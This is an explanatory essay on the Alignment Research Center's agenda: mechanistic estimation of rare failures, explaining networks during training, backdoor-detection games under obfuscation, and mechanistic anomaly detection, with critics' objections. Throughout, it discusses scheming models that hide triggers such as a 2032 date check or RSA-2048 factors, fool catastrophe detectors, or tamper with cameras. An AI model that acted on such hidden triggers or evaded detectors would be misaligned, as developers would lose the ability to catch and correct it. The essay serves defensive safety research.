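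The reader kept the code private, citing the risk of misuse, so outsiders can't check how the calculation works. The summary gives no comparison with sampling at equal compute, no test on noisy copies of the network and no total surprise. ATLAS may contain useful ideas, but on this evidence it does not meet either of the Center's yardsticks. (*candle-mi 0.1.8* includes code for scoring estimates of AlgZoo networks, which could help people check claims like this one.)

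### Whether safety requires this much detail

Meeting the Center's standard might take years of work on details unrelated to safety. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model will do something catastrophic may not need to know why it gets 4.7% of its sums wrong. One reader of *Returning to ARC* suggested that researchers start with small networks and drop unnecessary detail as they move to larger ones.

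Christiano rejected this, but he distinguished the structure that a network has learned, all of which an explanation should capture, from the unstructured detail in its behaviour. There is exponentially more unstructured detail, and he wants algorithms to capture it gradually as they get more compute. The standard therefore doesn't require anyone to explain why the network fails on each particular input.

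The Center also concedes part of the objection. In a footnote to *AlgZoo*, it attributes its ambition to its theoretical method, which tries to handle the worst case. It says it is more interested in applications such as estimating rare failures than in understanding for its own sake, and that partial success could bring practical benefits. It has shifted its focus from full understanding to matching sampling, which it generally considers easier, but it has not yet achieved even this for M(16,10).

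The best reason for a strict standard is still that an approximate account may miss a rarely triggered mechanism, since nobody knows in advance which details are harmless. A comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* notes that an explanation has limited capacity, and the method that builds it must use that capacity in a way that reliably explains any scheming by the model. An explanation that covered all the learned structure would do this without anyone having to decide what is relevant. A less complete explanation might be enough for safety, but only if there were some other reason to believe the missing parts contained nothing dangerous.

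## Whether explanations exist and can be found during training

The Center's plan requires that everything a network has learned has an explanation, and that a computer can find it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls these requirements two big bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than finding the regularity was.

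### Coincidences that need a reason

Christiano argues from the history of science that explanations exist. Suppose someone simulates balls bouncing around a billiard table and expects them to spread out evenly, but they gather on one side. Christiano claims that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually learned to predict the surprising result by analysing the dynamics. Neural networks are a clear exception. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but they can't work out the rate from how the model operates. Christiano believes that such a model is far more complicated than a billiard table but not different in kind.

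Neyman's 2025 post for the Alignment Research Center, *A computational no-coincidence principle*, starts from a similar rule proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Gowers's no-coincidence principle says that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 11 leave a remainder of 1. In a certain sense, the imbalance persists among larger primes. Mathematicians understand informally why this happens, but their only proof assumes strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis, so a reason in Gowers's sense can fall short of a proof.

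Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute, so the Center turned it into a conjecture about reversible circuits. Each gate in a reversible circuit gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can run the circuit backwards. In the conjecture, the circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

Take n = 20. About 1.1 trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is

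(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−2²⁰) ≈ 10^(−455,000)

The Center suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n small gates. For n = 20, this allows fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one to have the property by luck. Some circuits do have it, though, such as one that flips every bit and so turns 20 zeros at the end of an input into 20 ones. The Center expects every circuit with the property to have some structure that produces it.

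The conjecture is that there is a fast program, called a verifier, that takes a circuit and an explanation π and meets two conditions:

- for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short π makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes it accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of π grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

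The verifier doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first 20 bits unchanged and scrambles the other 40. There are then only 2²⁰ cases, each with a 2⁻²⁰ chance of violating the property, so about 37% of these circuits have the property by luck. The verifier has to accept all of those. To do so, it can accept every circuit that leaves the first 20 bits unchanged, even those without the property, because very few random circuits do this.

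If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, an accepted explanation would prove that the circuit has it. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof of this. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP. The Center regards its 99% version as a much weaker claim.

An earlier version of the conjecture was about explaining why a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. It had two flaws. A verifier could ignore the explanation and run the circuit on a few random inputs instead. Also, many natural ways of building random circuits mostly produce circuits whose output never changes, so there was no coincidence to explain.

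### What would refute the conjecture

Producing a single puzzling circuit probably wouldn't refute the conjecture. For a large circuit, we would need a proof to know that it has the property, and a short enough proof could serve as the explanation. Neyman points out that a refutation doesn't have to produce a circuit. Someone could show that every possible verifier misses some circuit with the property, without identifying which one.

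The conjecture could also fail for the less interesting reason that random reversible circuits often have the property. Hilton writes that the property would then no longer count as an outrageous coincidence, and the Center would have to abandon the conjecture. He thinks this is very unlikely. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that with a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting one of those versions would show that either the conjecture or the assumption is false.

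The conjecture may be impossible to prove even if it is true. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. There is little direct evidence so far. Neyman reports that small circuits generated by a method a reader suggested had the property for very obvious reasons, but obscure reasons are unlikely in small circuits. The Center says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

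### Random networks that behave like random functions

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is about circuits and may not carry over to neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for random networks that could replace the circuits. The outputs of such networks on different inputs must be almost independent over the random choice of weights. For wide, deep networks with suitably scaled weights, they find that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard Gaussian inputs.

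The function tanh meets this condition. ReLU doesn't, because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU fixes this.

To see why the average matters, consider how similar a layer's values are for two different inputs. If their correlation is k before the activation function φ, then in a very wide network the correlation in the next layer is

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²·k + 2a₂²·k² + 6a₃²·k³ + …) / E[φ²]

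where a₀, a₁ and so on are the coefficients of φ written in Hermite polynomials, the ones used in the half-space algorithm. The first coefficient, a₀, is the average of φ. If it isn't zero, even two unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer, because every neuron's average output adds something that both inputs share.

With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers and eventually approaches 1. With the shifted ReLU, it falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 and approaches 0. So a random ReLU network resembles a random function less as it gets deeper.

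Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ input vectors made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. They take no position on whether this version is true.

The details seem to need adjusting. Any one input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect one such input among 2ⁿ. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have no such input by chance, and no verifier can accept all of these networks while rejecting 99% of random networks. Considering only half of the output numbers would make the coincidence rare again.

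Random networks also approximate random functions less closely than reversible circuits do. The remaining dependence between a circuit's outputs is exponentially small. For random networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show only that this dependence shrinks as a power of the width, using an approximation that ignores some smaller effects.

### Explaining a network while it trains

The no-coincidence conjecture would be of little practical use if explanations took too long to find. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, which also covers finding the explanation. A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits, s, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, and produces the weights θ. The claim is that every T has a corresponding explaining algorithm E, which takes the same s, runs for at most a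 constant multiple of T's running time, and produces an explanation π. Given π, the estimator has to match sampling on average over s and the contexts c.

Because E has the same random bits as T, it can follow every step of training instead of working backwards from the finished weights. If E takes as long as T, the total computation doubles, which the Center considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe.

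Christiano is optimistic because mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting regularities by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated regularities, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. The Alignment Research Center has also argued that finding an explanation becomes a well-posed search problem once "explanation" has a formal definition.

Even a well-posed search can be too slow to be practical. The Alignment Research Center's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called this step the natural candidate for the Center's main technical risk, because the Center had no simple, intuitive argument for why the search should be tractable. Work on the AlgZoo networks is also discouraging. A network with 432 parameters takes very little computation to train, but the Center's researchers have put far more effort into explaining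 one and have not succeeded. However, they worked largely by hand after training had finished, so their work doesn't test an automatic method that follows training from the start.

### A two-layer network with a trained second layer

The first trained network that the Center seriously tried to analyse has one very wide hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random. Training sets only the second-layer weights, v, which combine the hidden values into a single number f(x). A final activation function, such as ReLU, turns f(x) into the output. The estimator has to work for every v, on average over the random first-layer weights.

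Cumulant propagation isn't suited to this problem, because training can produce a v for which the high-order cumulants it leaves out are large. Suppose training makes f(x) approximately equal to x₁ in one network and to x₁·x₂ in another, with standard Gaussian inputs. In both cases f has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third cumulant of 0. An estimate based on these three numbers would give an average output after ReLU of 0.399 for both networks. That is right for x₁, but the average for x₁·x₂ is 0.318. The difference first appears in the fourth cumulant, which is 0 for x₁ and 6 for x₁·x₂. For other values of v, it could first appear at a much higher order.

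The Center's solution is to put a description of f itself into π. It approximates f by a polynomial and writes this in Hermite polynomials. The coefficients of degree 1 form a list, those of degree 2 form a square table, those of degree 3 form a cube of numbers, and so on. (Having run out of Roman and Greek letters, the researchers named these tables after the Hebrew letter shin.)

For x₁·x₂, only the square table A is needed. It has ½ in row 1, column 2, and in row 2, column 1, and zeros everywhere else. When f has only degree-2 terms like this, its cumulants of order 2 and above follow from a short formula:

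k-th cumulant = 2^(k−1) · (k−1)! · tr(Aᵏ)

Here Aᵏ is the product of k copies of A, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For k = 2, 3 and 4, the traces are ½, 0 and ⅛, so the cumulants are 1, 0 and 6.

If f has terms of many degrees, the tables can combine in many more ways, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum over these combinations. The two problems to solve are obtaining the tables and adding up the sum.

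The Center considers the first problem solved when the hidden layer is wide enough. The explanation can be about as long as v, which has one number per hidden neuron. All the necessary tables fit into this space if there are fewer samples to match than hidden neurons. The Center also believes that an explaining algorithm could learn the tables while gradient descent trains v.

Computing the sum was still an unsolved problem when the Center described this work in November 2025. There is enough time to do it by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but if the layer is merely large, the estimator needs a faster way to combine the tables and a way to recognise combinations too small to matter. One idea is to stop computing a combination as soon as an intermediate table is so small that the whole combination must be negligible.

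The Center expects the finished algorithm to be complicated, so it may be slower than sampling in practice. It would also cover only networks with one hidden layer whose first layer of weights is not trained.

### Trained weights as ordinary draws from another distribution

For deeper networks, Hilton suggests giving the estimator advice about which high-order cumulants to track, and updating that advice slightly with each training step. The advice could be a new probability distribution over weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical random draw from it.

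The always-TRUE circuit from the discussion of surprise accounting is an example. Its constant output would be astonishing if all its gates were random, but it is ordinary for a circuit made of a random half and a negated copy of that half. If an estimator took the copying into account, it could treat the first half as random and work out the rest.

Describing the structure also makes the circuit shorter to write down, since one half and a copying rule are enough to reconstruct it. The Alignment Research Center has therefore considered using compression as explanation, in two steps:

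1. Find an estimator that needs no explanation and works on anything that cannot be efficiently compressed.
2. For everything else, let π be a compressed version. The estimator checks that π expands into the original weights and then analyses π.

A compressed description of a network is useful to an estimator only if it can be expanded efficiently. If only one network in 2¹⁰⁰ has some property, we can identify one of them by its position in a list of all the networks that have it, which saves about 100 bits. But making the list could take longer than the age of the universe. In the Center's proposal, expanding π has to take time proportional to the number of weights.

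AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned by playing against itself, is a more realistic example. It used no outside training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed could reproduce its weights, but running that program would repeat the whole training process. The Alignment Research Center speculates that the explanation might need to be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

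It is unclear whether an explaining algorithm would have time to find a good compression during training. Hilton also acknowledges that the proposal doesn't quite work as stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network applies a one-way function to its weights and uses the result as the weights for the rest of its computation. Training might try a trillion settings and keep one whose result begins with 40 zeros, which could strongly affect the output. The original weights would still look random, and nobody could quickly rebuild them from a shorter description. The explanation should instead compress the result of the one-way function, where the structure is. A general method would have to work out which of a network's many intermediate values to treat this way.

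### Hiding structure in finished weights

Someone could also hide a network's structure on purpose. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals as little as possible. In one type, called indistinguishability obfuscation, no fast algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021, assuming that certain well-studied problems are hard.

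Obfuscation is compatible with the bet that explanations exist. An obfuscated network still has a short explanation, consisting of the original program and the random bits used to obfuscate it. But in the worst case, no algorithm can feasibly recover this explanation from the finished weights. This is the Center's main reason for wanting to follow training, where it hopes to record each piece of structure as it forms.

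An outside auditor who received only a model's weights might therefore be unable to use the method. The developer would have to produce the explanation during training or share a detailed record of the training process.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when it is possible to detect a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. They define a game:

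1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

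The defender can read the function's full description. The random trigger prevents the attacker from choosing a pair of functions so alike that the defender can't tell which is the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small enough for the class of functions. One strategy is to collect the function's answers on random inputs, learn a new function from them, and check whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has about an 80% chance of containing no altered answers. A function learned from such a sample will usually give the original answer on the trigger, which exposes the change. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

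The same strategy is fast whenever functions of that class can be learned quickly from examples. But for circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

To prove this, they let the attacker start with an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. The backdoored version contains an altered key that works on every input except the trigger, and the opposite answer is written in for the trigger. Obfuscation hides the alteration. A defender who had the original key could easily detect the backdoor by computing the original answer and comparing it with the program's. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues think access to the training process might help against obfuscation in neural networks.

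For decision trees, inspecting the structure works better than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the attacker may change at most one answer in 2⁶⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the attacker's altered tree. Every input that reaches the same two leaves also has its answer changed, so the depths of these leaves must add up to at least 60 tests, and at least one leaf must be 30 or more tests deep.

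In the original tree, a random input has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. The defender can therefore report a backdoor if the suspicious input reaches such a leaf, which requires evaluating the tree only once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it relies on how the function arrives at its answer.

Similar checks can fail on other kinds of program. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that a single input triggers. Every gate in the formula receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looked for unusual activity at individual gates would see nothing wrong.

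The game is only an analogy for deceptive alignment. Nobody picks a deceptive model's trigger at random, so a defence that wins the game may fail against such a model. Christiano and colleagues are particularly wary of defences that learn a new function, because a similar learning process could have produced the deception. They think a mechanistic defence would be more likely to work against a deceptive model, but they have few examples of one. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction. A trained network might still be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer networks that nobody has tried to disguise.

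### Deciding what to include in an explanation

An explaining algorithm that follows every step of training still needs a rule for choosing what to record. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at the Center for just over a year, became sceptical of its programme and gave his reasons in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One of his main concerns is how to divide an explanation's limited capacity among all the things it might explain. He describes a plan to score explanations in a way that reflects the importance of each thing, and to have an algorithm build the explanation piece by piece within a compute budget. Matolcsi thinks that nothing interesting can be explained without solving this allocation problem, that it looks extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to solve it.

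The model that waits for 2032 shows why the problem is hard. The part that checks the date has almost no effect on how well the model performs in training, so an explanation chosen using a score based on training performance would cover that part briefly or not at all. But a network also has countless other details that don't affect performance, and an explanation that covered them all would be far too long.

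The Alignment Research Center drew attention to Matolcsi's posts on its own blog, but noted in a later post that he wrote them before most of the progress that followed the matching sampling principle, so they leave out much of what the Center now considers central. The principle does provide a definite score for an explanation, which is how accurate the estimator becomes with it. This score helps with common behaviour, but much less with behaviour as rare as the date check.

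Following the network through training offers a more direct reply to Matolcsi. If training built the date check through a series of weight changes, the explaining algorithm could record the check as it developed, even if the check later stopped affecting performance. Christiano's distinction between learned structure and unstructured detail also helps, because the explanation only has to include the learned structure. But each training step changes nearly every weight slightly, and most of those changes may be noise. The algorithm would have to detect the start of a date check among them, possibly long before the check had any visible effect. The Center has not yet shown how to do this, even for a small network.

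## From an estimate to a safer model

Suppose an explaining algorithm could follow a large model through training and record everything it learned, including a check for the year 2032. The developer would still have to use that record to make the model safer. *Competing with sampling* outlines a scheme for doing this:

1. Build a catastrophe detector, for example by having a group of language models investigate whether each output is suspicious.
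2. Search for a distribution of inputs on which the model triggers the detector as often as possible.
3. At the same time, adjust the model's weights so that it triggers the detector less often on that distribution.

This is a form of adversarial training. Adversarial training usually searches for individual inputs that make a model fail, but this method only has to find a distribution of inputs on which the estimated failure rate is high.

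The scheme depends on a good estimate of that rate. When failures are rare, almost every batch of sampled inputs gives an estimate of zero, so training has nothing to reduce. The Center wants to replace the sampled estimate with a mechanistic one, calculated from the weights and the explanation. The table lists what this requires and how much of it exists.

| Requirement | Current state |
|---|---|
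| A catastrophe detector | Developers could build one from today's language models, but a smarter model could fool it |
| An explanation of the trained model | An unfinished method for networks with one hidden layer and a trained second layer |
| A mechanistic estimator | Beats sampling on random MLPs that are wide enough for their depth |
| A description of the inputs | Formulas for artificial inputs, and a proposal for real ones |
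| Training on the estimate | One small experiment at the Center |

### Training without samples

Gradient descent computes how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Ordinary training estimates the loss from a batch of examples, while mechanistic training estimates it from the weights.

The small network from the first section shows the difference. Its weights for z₁ and z₂ are two arrows of length one, 53.13° apart, and its expected output is 0.399 × sin(angle/2), or 0.1784. A smaller angle gives a lower expected output, so we can find a change to the weights that lowers it without running the network on any input. For example, changing the weights for z₂ from 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.614 and 0.789 reduces the angle by one degree and the expected output to 0.1753.

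Wu and colleagues tested mechanistic training on a distillation task, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Both started with random weights and had four hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The teacher's hidden layers had width 16 and the student's had width 8. The loss was the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the 16 outputs and over Gaussian inputs.

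To estimate this loss without samples, the researchers treated the two networks as a single network with 24 values in each hidden layer and no connections between the teacher's part and the student's. Second-order cumulant propagation then gives approximate means, variances and covariances for the outputs. If A is one of the teacher's outputs and B is the matching output of the student, the loss for that output is

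(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

A student that always returned the teacher's average output would have a loss of Var(A), since the other terms would be zero. The output variance averaged 0.23. Wu and colleagues conclude from this figure that the student learned more than the averages under both mechanistic training and the ordinary method, stochastic gradient descent.

For a fair comparison, ordinary training used 36 random inputs per step, which took about as many FLOPs as one mechanistic estimate. Each method ran for 256 steps with its own tuned learning rate. Mechanistic training worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

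Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. First, cumulant propagation is only reliably accurate when the weights are random, and they become less random as the student learns. Second, a sampled loss is too high on some steps and too low on others, so its errors partly cancel over a training run. The mechanistic estimate has no random error, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step.

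### Why the trained model might generalise differently

Mechanistic training could be valuable even if it never became more efficient than ordinary training. Suppose a dangerous event occurs on one input in a billion and has a loss of 10 million, adding 0.01 to the expected loss. A training run on 100 million random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the event, in which case nothing in training discourages it. A sufficiently accurate mechanistic estimate would include the 0.01 from the start, so training could reduce it.

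Hilton expects a model trained this way to devote some of its capacity to avoiding the event, possibly at the expense of other tasks. He thinks such models would generalise very differently from ordinary ones, which would matter especially if the event became more common after training.

In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano contrasts this with the more common approach of measuring performance on the training inputs and adjusting training until the model also behaves well elsewhere. The Center wants to include behaviour on other inputs in the loss itself. If a deceptive model copies a trustworthy one on every training input, a loss based on behaviour cannot distinguish them, but a mechanistic loss could, since it would depend on how each model arrives at its outputs. Christiano thinks the method would therefore probably work even if training reliably produced models that do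 whatever gets them rewarded.

A reader asked why such a model wouldn't learn to fool the explanation too. Christiano replied that the Center would test any proposed algorithm against this case, by assuming that a schemer is trying to get a low loss and checking that the method still detects and penalises it. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, Mike Winer sees reason for optimism because the explaining algorithm would add each fact the model learned to the explanation. Even a plan that relied on chemistry no human knows would then raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

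All this is still a prediction, because the distillation experiment measured how quickly the student learned to copy a random teacher and did not test how the student behaved when the inputs changed.

### Learning the input distribution from data

The student's inputs came from a formula, but no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The Center proposes learning the input distribution from examples and then analysing the model mechanistically on the learned distribution.

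Winer illustrates this with inputs that are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from T recorded inputs, then calculate the model's average output over the Gaussian with that mean. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, as it does when one runs the model on the T inputs and averages the outputs, but is smaller by a constant factor.

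The factor can be large for rare events. Suppose the input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model outputs 1 when the input exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, this happens with probability 0.00135. With 1,000 recorded inputs, counting how many exceed 3 gives a standard error of 0.0012, almost as large as the probability. Estimating the mean from the same inputs and calculating the probability from it gives a standard error of about 0.00014.

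This only works if the inputs are Gaussian. If one input in a hundred came from a second Gaussian centred on 4, the true probability would be about 0.0098. The method would still fit a single Gaussian, with a mean of about 0.04, and would estimate 0.0015 no matter how many inputs it had.

Real inputs would need a much richer description. Winer mentions a diffusion model, a generative network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic data, but a trained generator would probably need its own explanation. Winer says the Center has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem, but now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions.

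A simple version of the idea has already worked on real data. Wu and colleagues report that Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained small models mechanistically on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They described each digit's images by their cumulants and approximated the values inside the network as Gaussian.

Matolcsi, the former Center researcher, doubts that such methods can estimate how often rare failures will happen in real use. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 recorded prompts and the three are independent, the probability of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write untrue and unnecessary prompts may be more likely to write unkind ones. That correlation would come from how people write prompts,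 so analysing the model wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

According to Matolcsi, the Center answers that an estimator needs only the information about the world that the model contains. If the weights represent the correlation, the explanation should include it. Matolcsi considers this a reasonable standard for detecting a schemer, but he doesn't expect a model to contain any information about how often it will misbehave by accident.

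He also says that after a year at the Center he still couldn't explain what the phrase "what the model knows" means. It might mean the probability that a scheming model assigns to seeing its signal to act. But extracting that probability would be much like extracting any other belief a model is hiding, an older problem that the Center calls eliciting latent knowledge. Methods for propagating distributions through a network don't obviously help with this problem.

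### Training against the estimate

An estimate too unreliable to use as a true failure rate might still be useful as a quantity to minimize in training. Matolcsi finds this idea promising and supports trying it with much simpler tools, but he is less hopeful about the Center's version.

One difficulty is that a person or an algorithm has to find and describe a distribution in which every input looks realistic and on which the model might fail, without knowing any input that makes it fail.

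Training might also reduce the estimate without reducing the risk. The detector in the earlier example needs three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Suppose training halves each probability but also gives all three conditions a common cause. If the estimator missed the common cause, its estimate would fall from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 10⁻¹⁹, even though the risk had risen to 5 × 10⁻⁷. To prevent this, the explanation would have to be updated for every relevant change that training makes, including changes it makes because they lower the estimate.

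Some triggers are too improbable for even a correct estimate to help. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A schemer could behave well until its input contains the two primes, which it can recognise by multiplying them. Nobody can deliberately include these primes in a training distribution, and in a distribution of random guesses, the right pair would appear with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A correct estimate of this probability would be far too small to affect training.

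According to Matolcsi, the Center acknowledged this problem and thought solving it would need a more sophisticated form of low probability estimation, but had no specific proposal. Christiano's comments of August 2026 suggest a direction, because he wants a loss that covers what would happen in situations developers can't create in the lab, which could include the model seeing the correct primes. He doesn't explain how to calculate such a loss.

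Matolcsi mainly worries that the estimates themselves may be impossible. His example is to give ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A reply could lead to those words in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up all their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there. The Center again replies that it only needs to know as much as the model does. Matolcsi wrote this before the work on random MLPs showed that a mechanistic method could estimate small probabilities well, though that result concerns a single threshold in an untrained network.

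### Outputs that look good for the wrong reasons

The detector is another weak point. If a model is smarter than its detector, training could lower the estimate by teaching the model to fool the detector. To address this, the Center proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks good for the usual reasons.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The task is to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in place from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way.

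*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, also by Matolcsi, describes how this was supposed to work. Researchers would collect many cases in which the cameras showed the diamond and nobody could have tampered with the cameras. They would then find an explanation of why the cameras showed the diamond, which would have to include the fact that it was there. For each new case, an algorithm would check whether the same explanation still accounted for the images. If someone had stolen the diamond and faked the images, the explanation would no longer account for them, and the algorithm would raise an alarm.

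Winer says a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But he admits nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He says he can't begin to describe how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at the Center can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while they try to explain ordinary good performance. *MAD Agenda*, a plan from outside the Center, proposes some concrete conjectures as steps towards a solution.

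Researchers can still test anomaly detectors without a formal conjecture. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that worked very well on some tasks, but none that worked across all models and tasks. They think current techniques may be good enough when little is at stake. These results are only indirect evidence about the Center's idea, which requires a kind of explanation that nobody can yet produce for a language model.

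Matolcsi begins his objections with an easier version of the problem that the Center often studied. In this version, developers trust a slow model and have trained a fast, untrusted one to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case in which the two would disagree, and the algorithm has to detect it without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that having the slow model helps. The slow model could be a chess program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game, while the fast model is a neural network. They may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match parts of the network to parts of the search.

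Without a trusted model, it is unclear which unusual cases should raise an alarm. Suppose thieves attack the vault with nanobots, which never appeared in the examples, and the AI system guarding it defeats them with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason. Matolcsi doubts that any rule could accept this case and still reject tampering. He expects false alarms even when a thief brings an unfamiliar drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in stranger situations.

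The Center answered that incomplete tampering tends to leave contradictions. If an honest AI system carries out only half of its plan, the thief may get the diamond, but both cameras will show an empty vault. If a dishonest system fakes only one of two camera feeds, only one camera will show the diamond. One could therefore remove parts of a plan, predict what the cameras would show, and treat any contradiction as a sign of tampering.

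Matolcsi likes this idea but sees several problems with it. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, though he thinks a more efficient search could handle this. The test could miss an AI system that hires people to fake the feeds, since half of a hiring plan might well produce no tampering. It could also flag an honest system. If a thief tries to fake both feeds and the system protects both, removing half of the system's actions leaves one feed fake and the other real. The Center acknowledged this last problem and had no solution.

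He also argues that a schemer's betrayal might not count as an anomaly. The schemer cooperates during training because this helps it gain power, and later betrays its developers for the same reason. An alarm that responds only to unusual reasons might not go off. An explanation could still be useful, because it would have to include the schemer's reason for cooperating. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that if we understood why a model performs well in training, we could predict when it would stop performing well. For example, it might tell the truth only when it believes it is being trained. That would be a prediction about future behaviour, though, not a check on a particular output.

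Despite his objections, Matolcsi has more hope for anomaly detection than for low probability estimation. He doesn't expect it to solve alignment in the worst case, but he thinks it might produce techniques useful alongside other safety methods.

### Defining good behaviour

Even a detector that no model could fool would need a definition of bad behaviour. Winer says the pipeline requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores each output or each resulting state of the world. The function could be far too slow to run in practice, since the estimator would only have to estimate its average.

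Winer doesn't expect anyone to write down morality as a short list of rules. He prefers an AI system that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement. The system would have to improve the user's situation without manipulating the judgement that determines its score. Winer regards this as a technical problem, and thinks that if the Center's tools work at all, they could be used to train a model to meet this goal. But he calls the problem the most neglected part of the agenda and says the Center won't be able to test solutions for years.

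The commenter under *Returning to ARC* who compared a model to an employee following instructions doubts that any analysis of a model could be enough. In the commenter's view, alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant, the circumstances and the consequences. To use an explanation for alignment, someone has to decide which differences between computations matter. There are countless valid ways to simplify a network, for example to predict its outputs or to recover the algorithms it has learned, and the weights don't determine which simplification reflects what people want.

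The commenter accepts that a mechanistic explanation could provide strong assurance about specific properties, such as whether a system read data it shouldn't have or took an irreversible action without asking. But in these cases, people have already turned their wishes into a precise question. The commenter thinks this step is the central problem of alignment and that technical methods don't address it.

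The argument is correct that the weights cannot define good behaviour, but the Center's scheme takes its definition from the detector, which can draw on human judgement and on facts outside the model. The objection still applies to behaviour that the detector doesn't cover. A model with a tiny estimated probability of catastrophe would be safer in the ways that the detector covers, but it could still misinterpret requests or give poor answers.

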